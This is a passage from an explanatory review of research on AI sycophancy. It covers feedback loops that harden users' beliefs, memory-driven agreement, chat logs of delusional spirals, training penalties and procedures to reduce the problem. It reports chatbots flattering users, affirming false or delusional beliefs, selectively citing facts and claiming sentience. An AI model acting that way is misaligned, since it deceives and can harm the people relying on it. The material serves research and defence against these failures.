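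Real reactions vary by chance, so Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who clicks on an item with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For items that grow on the user, a click raises interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The expected change is therefore

δ(2p − 1)

This is zero when interest is 0, about 0.46δ when interest is 1, and about 0.91δ when interest is 3. The more the user likes the item, the more likely they are to click on it and then like it even more.

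The general condition for runaway drift is similar. Interest must be able to move further up at every level above some threshold, and further down at every level below it. That alone guarantees that interest will eventually pass any limit, though it may come back. If the size of single steps is also limited, and the expected change at both extremes is outward by at least a fixed amount, interest eventually moves in one direction without limit and never returns.

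The recommender affects how quickly this happens. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time, a system that had exact information about the user's interests and always showed the favourites soon narrowed those interests to about five items. Showing items at random caused the slowest drift but didn't prevent it. Some systems also explore, which means showing items that aren't predicted to be favourites. With exact information about the user's interests, a little random exploration sped up the drift because it uncovered the items whose appeal grew quickest, but more exploration slowed it.

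Adding new items to the catalogue helped more reliably. With a fixed catalogue, a system that runs forever must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the system can cap how often it shows each item. In the simulations, drift stopped when the catalogue grew this fast and the system kept exploring, but continued if the system always showed the user's favourites.

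These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people react. Jiang and colleagues had no direct measure of anyone's interests. They cite some studies of real platforms that found echo chambers and others that did not.

### Distorted data and narrowing trust

A feedback loop can also distort a system's data even when users' tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. When they trained a recommender once, users with similar tastes temporarily made slightly more similar choices. When they retrained it every round on all earlier choices, users' behaviour kept growing more alike, beyond what their tastes justified and without a matching gain in how well the items suited them.

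The recommender in the simulation treated each choice as evidence of the user's taste, even though its own suggestions had partly shaped those choices. A developer who trains each new assistant on ratings of the previous one's answers could make the same mistake. The simulation results suggest that one such round might do little lasting harm, but that the harm adds up over many rounds.

Confidence can produce a similar narrowing without any recommender. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulated networks of up to 1,000 people who all tried to estimate the same quantity, whose true value was 0.5. Everyone reported their estimate honestly and updated it by Bayes' rule. But each person listened only to people whose estimates fell in the range

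μ ± βσ

where μ is the person's own estimate, σ is their uncertainty and β is their open-mindedness. Someone with an estimate of 0.7, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a β of 1 listens to views between 0.5 and 0.9. Agreement from others makes this person more certain. Once the uncertainty has halved, they listen only to views between 0.6 and 0.8, and no longer hear from anyone who has the right answer.

Most estimates moved towards the truth, but some people became certain of a false value. Larger networks made this worse, because even people with extreme views could find enough others who agreed. Broadcasting the true value to everyone reduced the number of extreme beliefs, but mainly early on, before people had become confident. Adding people who sought out disagreement helped little. When they made up a fifth of the network, the similarity of beliefs between connected people fell by about 2%.

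### What carries over to a chatbot

The link between confidence and narrowing trust probably carries over best. In Gor and colleagues' study, confident quiz teams also missed more of the corrections they were offered, although they still accepted most. A chatbot user with a rare belief doesn't need a large network to find agreement, because an assistant can immediately write a supporting argument for almost any view.

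The idea that user and system change each other also applies to chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence runs mostly from a social media feed to its user, but in both directions between a chatbot and its user. This overstates the difference, since a feed that learns from clicks also responds to its user. But a chatbot responds within seconds to what the user has just written, and it addresses the user's own reasons.

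Adding new items would not protect a chatbot user as it protects the simulated user, because a hundred differently worded replies can all support the same belief. In the tenant's case, the repeated item is the claim that the deduction is unlawful.

Beliefs can also be tested in ways that interests can't. Someone's interest in cat videos can grow for years without being wrong, but the landlord or a court may firmly challenge the tenant's belief. Beliefs that are never tested are closer to the runaway case.

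The retraining result applies only where a system keeps learning from its users. A chatbot's underlying network normally stays fixed between versions, so only the conversation and any stored memory adapt to one person. Developers train the next version on data from many people. This could spread errors that many users share, but a mistake made by only one user would have little influence.

### Beliefs that lock in

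*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how confidence can grow when many users and one AI system estimate the same quantity. Each user gathers evidence and also treats the AI's stated belief as independent evidence. But the AI formed that belief partly from the users' beliefs, so users count their evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

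Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. With n users, one trip around the loop multiplies the echo of earlier beliefs by

nλ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early evidence then decide the outcome, and people become certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the number above 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in.

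For a single user, the formula is more reassuring. Suppose the assistant has no evidence of its own and mirrors the tenant's confidence (λ₁ = 1), and the tenant gives its replies half weight (λ₂ = 0.5). Each round then adds half as much confidence as the one before. The tenant ends up about as sure as someone with twice as much evidence, but new evidence can still lead them to the truth. An assistant that expressed twice the tenant's confidence could lock in a false belief only if the tenant gave its replies more than half weight.

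Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. In each round, the authority combined everyone's beliefs into one statement and sent it back. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four contested topics converged near one extreme. However, the simulation included no outside evidence, and a model told to trust an authority may defer to it more easily than a person would.

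Their real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. For the heaviest users, all six estimates of the updates' effect on variety were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

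Qiu and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, since a model update may change what people use the model for. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more error. Sycophancy would be unlikely to reduce variety, because an assistant that agreed with everyone would tend to preserve their disagreements.

### Three weeks of personal advice

The most direct test of repeated chatbot use is the fourth study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group without one. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm.

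People's certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session, and it was no higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. People who used the challenging assistant were less certain. People also rated themselves no further above average with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, unlike in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

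Only users' feeling that the assistant understood them grew over time. This feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic assistant were more inclined to act on its advice. They also came closer to preferring its advice over advice from friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and persisted. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people.

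After three weeks, people had grown more attached to the agreeable assistant but no more confident in themselves. This only partly fits the slow loop, in which people's confidence and their liking for the assistant are supposed to rise together. Attachment could still do harm later if people stop consulting friends who would correct them.

However, the study didn't fully test that loop. The researchers erased the chat history after every session, so the assistant couldn't adapt to a person over time. Participants also chose from 16 topics and had no particular reason to keep returning to one belief. Because the topics had no correct answers, the study can't show whether errors grew. About 16% of people with an assistant didn't finish all 12 sessions, but dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

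### Memory and long conversations

Memory could complete the part of the feedback loop that the three-week study left open. A user's growing certainty doesn't show in a neutral question asked in a new conversation, but an assistant with memory may have a record of it from earlier ones. When the tenant asks only whether a cleaning charge is allowed, for example, the assistant may have a record that the tenant thinks landlords routinely cheat.

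*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students in the US sent their everyday questions to a chatbot, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models personal-advice scenarios, either alone, with these histories, or with short memory profiles drawn from them. They used another language model to check whether each reply said that the person asking had done anything wrong.

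Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation raised it by 25%, but the profile made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed agreement in GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, so memory doesn't have to make an assistant more agreeable.

Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after artificial conversations that contained no real user's history. When the models explained political topics, however, their replies leaned further towards a participant's views only if the model could infer those views from the history. A long conversation may therefore make a model more agreeable in general and also better at guessing what a particular person wants to hear.

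Other researchers have built tests for memory. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs neutral questions with stored memories that contain false or extreme views. Models usually reinforced the stored belief when a question was open-ended, although nobody was pressing them to agree. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines three popular memory systems that extract short notes from old conversations and insert them into new ones. It concludes that such systems may increase sycophancy. These tests use situations designed to reveal the problem, so they provide little evidence of how often it arises in ordinary use.

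How an assistant should use a memory depends on the question. A tenant's address is useful in a letter to the landlord, but the tenant's opinion of landlords shouldn't affect an explanation of the law. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) looks at personal agents that decide what to save. If such an agent agrees with a user's mistaken claim and saves it as a fact, the error can affect many later tasks.

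None of these experiments followed people as they read an adapting assistant's replies and changed their beliefs in response. The experiments show that an assistant can become more sycophantic with use, but the three-week study suggests that users don't necessarily become more certain.

### When the loop becomes extreme

Chat logs from people who developed delusions cover long exchanges in which both sides could change. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages may have kept people talking, or may have resulted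 from talking for so long.

The logs come from people who volunteered them because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary heavy users, whose chatbots might have flattered them almost as often. It is good evidence that extreme loops like those simulated by Chandra and colleagues happen to real people, but it can't show how common they are or whether a chatbot caused any of the delusions.

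*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on conversation logs from 18 affected people. It replays parts of the conversations and has the newer models write the next reply. The models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals, although another chatbot had already helped to lead each conversation astray. The test therefore shows that newer models can continue a spiral, but it doesn't show whether they would have started it.

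Au Yeung and colleagues describe the clinical evidence as limited to media reports, individual cases and early observational data. Most reported cases began with ordinary use and developed gradually. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Nobody outside the company has checked this estimate. It also includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with a chatbot, so it isn't a count of delusional feedback loops.

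## What changing the assistant does to the loop

Developers can weaken the loop without removing all sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a naive user talking to a truthful assistant that has two facts to choose from. The user's false belief has a tipping point of 80% when 70% of the assistant's replies are sycophantic, and no tipping point when 35% are. But an assistant with many true facts to choose from behaves almost like one that invents them, so the same reduction would only raise the tipping point from 54% to about 69%. Developers therefore have to reduce the selective use of true facts as well as open agreement with false claims.

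### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that acts on the training loop. Raters can still prefer agreement, but their preference no longer makes the next version of the model more agreeable.

The penalty enforces one condition: training may not raise the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief above its level in the base model. Many possible assistants meet this condition. Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced and prove that there is only one. To get it, a developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, then trains as usual. The smallest sufficient amount is

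λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement anyway, so the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, 30% of the base model's answers agreed with a false claim, agreement earned one extra unit of reward, and training at strength 1 raised agreement to 54%. Here m₁/m₀ = e, so λ = 1, and the penalty cancels the extra unit and returns agreement to 30%. Because every agreeing answer loses the same amount, training still favours the clearer and more useful answers within each group.

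The right penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. In the earlier example of plausible and absurd agreeing answers, agreement had a slightly lower average reward than correction, yet the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 units at strength 1 and 0.38 at strength 5. Because the penalty changes with strength, a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

The penalty prevents agreement from rising but leaves it at the original 30%. Reducing agreement to 14% in the first example would take a penalty of two units. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. Penalising agreement with every belief would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

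Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all false beliefs, which holds agreement at the base rate on average but can leave it higher on some claims. Suppose agreement earns one extra unit on half of all false claims and one unit less on the other half, with a base rate of 30% on both. At strength 1, a shared penalty of about 0.2 keeps average agreement at about 30%, but the rate is 49% on the first half and 11% on the second.

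The main practical obstacle is detecting agreement. A developer could use another language model as a judge, train a small classifier, or read a signal from the model's internal state. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), a study of how wording affects sycophancy, compared a judge based on GPT-4 with human labels for 500 open-ended replies and found that they matched on 86.4%. *Beacon* (2025) avoids grading free text by making a model choose between two fixed answers, but a training penalty has to work on answers the model writes itself.

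A detector good enough for measurement may still fail in training, because training pushes the model towards the answers the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches open agreement but misses selective evidence, and that the base model's 30% consists of 24% open agreement and 6% selective evidence. The next table shows the effect of a one-unit penalty on the answers the detector catches.

| Strength of training | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with the penalty | Selective evidence as a share of that agreement |
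|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 67% | 83% |

The penalty reduces agreement in both trained models. But most of the agreement that remains after strong training takes the form of selective evidence, which users find harder to notice.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 test of a related method. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward when selecting the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell. It remains untested whether the minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

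### Instructions built into the product

An instruction in the system prompt can change the answer link, which is the influence of the user's belief on the model's reply. Adding one takes little effort, and a developer can change it within hours, as OpenAI did during the GPT-4o episode. Whether it works seems to depend on what the model is told to do.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports the largest improvement. It tested eight versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 models on 350 prompts written to invite sycophancy. A one-paragraph instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises reduced the models' average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On prompts in which users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities, the score fell from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer instruction to fact-check the claim and state a position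 before answering averaged 1.42 and did worse than the shorter one in seven of the eight versions.

A Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included the author and family members. An outside model gave somewhat lower scores on average, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but scoring error alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Bhalla and Gligorić found a plain instruction much less reliable. They told six models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer, then asked them contested debate questions. The instruction only partly reduced sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and increased it in Llama 4 Scout. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when sycophancy was usually strongest.

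These results may differ because Keough's paragraph told the model to do something specific, challenge false premises, and many of the prompts contained a premise the model could check. Bhalla and Gligorić's instruction told the model what to avoid, on questions with no settled answer. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples of a short reasoning routine. The model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, works out an answer from general knowledge, states what it would say if it ignored the user, and gives a final answer. At medium certainty, Llama 4 Scout had been choosing an answer about nine times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. With the routine, the ratio fell to about 1.2. Some of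 the improvement may come from reasoning of any kind, because the routine gave the models room to reason, while those with the plain instruction had to answer in one word.

The routine overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to go against users on these questions. Its average score moved from about −0.06 to −0.23, which made it about 60% as likely to choose an answer when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. Its answers still depend on the user's opinion, but in the opposite direction to sycophancy.

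Huang and colleagues tested nine openly available models on personal dilemmas and on statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. Telling the models to judge independently tended to reduce sycophancy, while requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased it. But in open-ended advice, most models remained highly affirming under nearly every wording. In two of the study's three sets of questions, the user was always counted as wrong, so a model that disagreed with everyone would have received a perfect score on them.

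A product can also change the user's message before answering it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that asking a model to turn a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I'm certain this deduction is unlawful" would become "Is this deduction lawful?" Rewriting the message as a separate first step worked best, although the models were still less sycophantic when the user had originally asked a question. AISI suggests that developers put the rewriting step in a model's standing instructions so that users don't have to do it themselves.

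Corrections made late in a conversation may not last. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested prompts on models talking to simulated users with delusional beliefs. When a model was told at the fourth turn to be honest, it disagreed openly but returned to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. The model correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so it didn't lack the necessary knowledge.

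Luthra suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh the model's own earlier validating replies. The samples were small, most tests used only Claude Haiku 5.5, and none tested this explanation directly. The explanation does fit the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, in which a chatbot's delusional messages had a lasting effect on its later ones. An instruction that weakens the answer link may therefore do more at the start of a conversation than after the assistant has agreed several times.

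### Models that stop accepting corrections

Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that the deduction is lawful. It should keep that answer if the tenant only replies, "I don't think that's right," but change it if the tenant pastes in a clause of the lease that allows tenants to repaint. Training the chatbot to resist the first kind of reply can also make it ignore the second.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how often models gave up correct answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. They tested four openly available models with three to eight billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a reference note that supported the correct answer. Before any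 extra training, three of the models gave up 50% to 74% of their correct answers, while the fourth, Qwen3, gave up 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes after seeing the note.

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. In one version, the better replies kept a correct answer under pressure. Another version also included replies that corrected a mistake in response to evidence. The next table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

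| Type of question | Correct answers given up, after training to resist | Mistakes corrected, after training to resist | Correct answers given up, after training on both | Mistakes corrected, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
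| Multi-step arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model to resist pressure made it firmer on every type of question, but much worse at accepting evidence on two of them. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence avoided that loss, but made it give way to pressure more often on arithmetic. Across four models and four types of question, the combined training failed to improve at least one of the two responses in seven of sixteen cases.

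Suppose that when Llama checks claims, every correct answer is challenged with empty pressure and every wrong one with good evidence. By a rough calculation, Llama would end up right about 35% of the time without extra training. Training it only to resist pressure would leave that figure at about 35%, because it would keep more of its correct answers but correct fewer of its mistakes. Training it both to resist empty pressure and to accept good evidence would raise the figure to about 51%. In a test that used only empty pressure, the first kind of training would look like a clear success.

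Training can also backfire on a model that already resists pressure. After it was trained to resist pressure, Qwen3 abandoned more correct answers on all four types of question. Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they trained models only on examples of good replies.

Researchers looked inside the models for a cause and found that the components that contributed most to giving in under pressure overlapped substantially with those that contributed most to accepting evidence. This overlap also creates a problem for activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it is answering. Researchers estimate the direction in which that state shifts when the model gives in, then push the state the opposite way. The direction for giving in partly coincided with the direction for accepting evidence, so pushing the state away from giving in also pushed it away from accepting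 evidence.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two directions before steering. This brought modest improvements on questions about common misconceptions, but they depended on the model. Internal methods may therefore become more selective, but these results don't support using them as a simple control for sycophancy.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) labels one internal feature as detecting and rejecting the user's pretence. The sample text for that feature includes a reply telling someone that their inquiry "comes across quite shallow". Another risk, then, is that strengthening such a feature could make an assistant more dismissive without making it better informed.

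The notes in the experiments by Ma and colleagues always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would have looked perfectly rational. A fuller test would include misleading notes. The models did distinguish between sources to some extent, correcting only 40% to 56% of their mistakes when the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim. Some caution about users' claims is sensible, but it may also make the assistant harder to correct with good evidence from a user than with the same evidence from a document.

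Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni built this distinction into PARROT, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer after someone states a falsehood with authority. Its eight categories separate a model that keeps a correct answer from one that keeps a wrong answer. A test that counted only how often answers changed would rate the two as equally resistant.

### Evidence chosen without regard to the user's view

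An assistant can avoid both flattery and stubbornness if it selects facts without regard to the user's opinion. In the number-rule experiment, random triples helped people find the rule more often than triples chosen to contradict their guesses. A developer could try to get the same independence for ordinary questions in three steps.

First, one copy of the model rewrites the tenant's message as a neutral question. It keeps the facts, such as the blue wall and the wording of the lease, and removes the tenant's opinion. A second copy, which hasn't seen the conversation, then answers the question and lists the facts that matter most. Finally, the assistant talking to the tenant passes on the whole list and explains how it applies to the case.

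AISI's results support the first step, and Luthra's suggest that the second copy could recognise a false claim that the first had been affirming. None of these studies tests the whole procedure. The slant could also return if the rewriting step kept a loaded phrase such as "illegal deduction", or if the final step mentioned the rule about wear and tear but left out the exception for a change of colour. The developer would need to check that the tenant received the facts that the second copy selected.

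This procedure weakens the answer link and makes the tenant's confidence more trustworthy. If the assistant agrees, the tenant may still become surer, but with good reason, because agreement is real evidence when the assistant could have disagreed.

Softening the assistant's tone doesn't have this effect, because it mainly changes the approval link and leaves the choice of facts just as slanted. Telling the assistant to contradict the user doesn't help either. If it objects to everything, its objections carry no information, and a tenant who would be right 70% of the time alone would be right only 30% of the time if they yielded to every objection.

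Ignoring the user's view completely also has a drawback, because users sometimes know more than the model. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, correct suggestions from users often led a mistaken model to the right answer. The assistant could keep this benefit by forming an independent answer first and then considering the user's reasons openly. If the tenant produces the lease clause, the chatbot can say that the clause changes the answer and explain why, but the tenant's insistence alone is not a reason to change it.

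The procedure would also use more computing and slow down answers. It might please users less, as happened with an assistant that put accuracy first in Naveed and Fain's study. If the developer then trained the next version on user ratings, the slant could return through the approval link. Independent evidence and an agreement penalty therefore address different parts of the loop, and a developer might need both.

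### What developers measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports markedly less sycophancy than in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both is useful because a model can appear less sycophantic just by becoming colder. But a test for a discouraging tone can't show whether the model still accepts good evidence, since it could politely reject a correct argument.

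Tests that only record whether a model refused a request can miss much of its sycophancy, because a model can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it. In Keough's audit, the judge's verdict on whether the model had refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores. The audit also found that newer models weren't always less sycophantic. Sycophancy rose sharply from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, and the best Gemini 3.0 version averaged 1.42 across all the instructions, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

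Measurements like these score what the model writes, so they cover the answer link but don't show whether users become more confident or make worse decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic researchers helped write, comes closer because it looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs. But it had no comparison with what the same people would have believed after talking to a different assistant.

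A developer could test this by randomly giving volunteers either the current model or its planned replacement and asking them, before and after the chat, how confident they are in a checkable claim. If OpenAI had also measured calibration in its trial of the GPT-4o update, it could have learned whether the users who liked the new version were becoming more confident in false claims.

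## What changing the user or the procedure does to the loop

People can also protect their decisions without changing the model. One simple way is to make a first judgement before reading the assistant's advice, so that the advice can't shape it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed to either guilt or innocence, and people rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a verdict from a supposed AI, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and half afterwards.

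In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong verdict. The people who judged first then saw the verdict and had to confirm or change their judgment. At that step, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI's mistake, while 32 chose "medium", which also counted as wrong. Some doubt about their own judgment was reasonable, because the AI had been right twice and nobody had told them how reliable it was. Still, the wrong advice undid most of the benefit of judging first.

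A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, had a similar result. They judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdicts were 9 to 10 points closer to what the witness statements implied. After seeing the verdicts, 31% of them were right in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the other group.

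Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which judging first worked better. In one, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's. In the other, people tried to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less often than those who saw it first. The results may differ because Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, which made that verdict the starting point for the final answer.

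Practising a task without AI first doesn't seem to stop people from adopting the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or more light cells. The AI was wrong about every image with one mixture of dark and light cells. In their third experiment, people who began without AI misclassified 7% of these images, but 37% once the AI's labels appeared. People who began with the AI misclassified 37%, and still misclassified 33% after the researchers switched it off. A person who has learned an assistant's mistakes may therefore repeat them when deciding alone.

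Earlier practice gave no protection in this experiment, but the people who practised first did not commit to an answer on each later image before seeing the AI's label. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether doing so would protect them.

### Keeping the answer private

Deciding first creates a new problem when the adviser is a chatbot. The AI systems in these experiments gave fixed verdicts, but a chatbot that reads the tenant's answer may agree with it. If the tenant asks before deciding, the assistant's answer can influence the tenant's. If the tenant decides and then reveals the answer, the influence can run the other way. Agreement is strong evidence only if neither answer has influenced the other, which suggests a procedure with three steps:

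1. The tenant privately writes down an answer, the main reason for it and how sure they are.
2. They ask the chatbot in a new conversation, with memory switched off, without revealing their answer.
3. They compare the two answers and check any disagreement against another source, such as official guidance.

The earlier example shows how much this could help. The tenant is right 70% of the time, an independent assistant is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In the first row below, the tenant simply adopts the assistant's answer 60% of the time. In the second, the assistant simply agrees with the tenant 60% of the time. The last column assumes that checking a disagreement always reveals the right answer.

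| Procedure | How often the answers differ | Chance that an agreed answer is right | Final accuracy after checking disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first, then decide | 15% | 83% | 86% |
| Decide first and reveal the answer | 15% | 76% | 80% |
| Decide privately, then ask | 38% | 90% | 94% |

The private procedure works better because it exposes more disagreements, but the tenant then has more to check. The procedure cannot reveal the 6% of cases in which both answers are wrong.

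Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with a chatbot. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues come close to testing the first two steps, because their AI never saw people's answers. Final decisions were no more accurate, but participants had nowhere to check a disagreement, which suggests that the third step matters a great deal. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should judge first, the AI should then look for possible errors, and an outside reviewer or committee should settle any disagreement.

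Writing an answer down could also make people defend it. Bailey and colleagues found that people already tend to give advice too little weight. A tenant who treats every disagreement as the chatbot's mistake would gain nothing from a more independent chatbot.

The gain may also be small when the assistant's slant is mild. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people told the default assistant which way they leaned, and the assistant still reduced their errors on tasks with a correct answer. After comparing the two answers, the tenant can still show the chatbot their reasons, in case one changes its conclusion.

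### How to put the question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask don't tell*, ran the experiments behind AISI's finding that models are less sycophantic when asked questions than when given statements. They wrote 40 questions without clear answers, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". Three models answered all 440 prompts, and two of those models graded the replies for sycophancy.

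Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, 24 percentage points lower than replies to statements. Among statements, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly.

Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring. The graders looked for signs such as excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with. The median score was also only 1 out of 15. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. But the researchers tested only single replies to artificial prompts, and nobody used the answers to make decisions.

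A question can also invite a particular answer without stating an opinion. In Parikh's tests, models said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time on average. They said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, and 31% of the time when the user had named both Luna and Willow. Parikh asked about each name separately, so a model that always picked exactly one of the two would have said yes half the time. At 71%, models must often have approved of both. A yes to "Should I go with Luna?" is therefore weak evidence that Luna is better.

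The tenant needs an answer that would be the same whichever side they were on. Ending the question with "right?" isn't a good way to get one. Many newer models agree less when a user does this, but their answers may still depend on which side the user is on.

The tenant might first have written:

> I'm certain my landlord can't charge me for repainting. It's just wear and tear, so I should contest it, right?

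A more neutral version would be:

> A tenant painted one wall of a rented flat dark blue. The landlord wants to keep part of the deposit to repaint it. Under the law here, may the landlord do this, or not? Give the main rules on each side, then your answer.

The new version is worded as a question, names both possible answers and leaves out the tenant's certainty. It also includes a request for rules on both sides, which is meant to bring out the exception for a change of colour, but neither study tested such a request.

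Even so, better wording may make the advice more independent without improving the decision much. Koyuturk and colleagues trained people in prompting and found no detectable effect on their final rankings.

### Warnings and lessons

With warnings, users have to allow for sycophancy themselves. In their banner experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues compared three warnings with no warning. One said only that the chatbot was AI, the kind of label that recent legislative proposals focus on. It had no detectable effect. Another said that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that such agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

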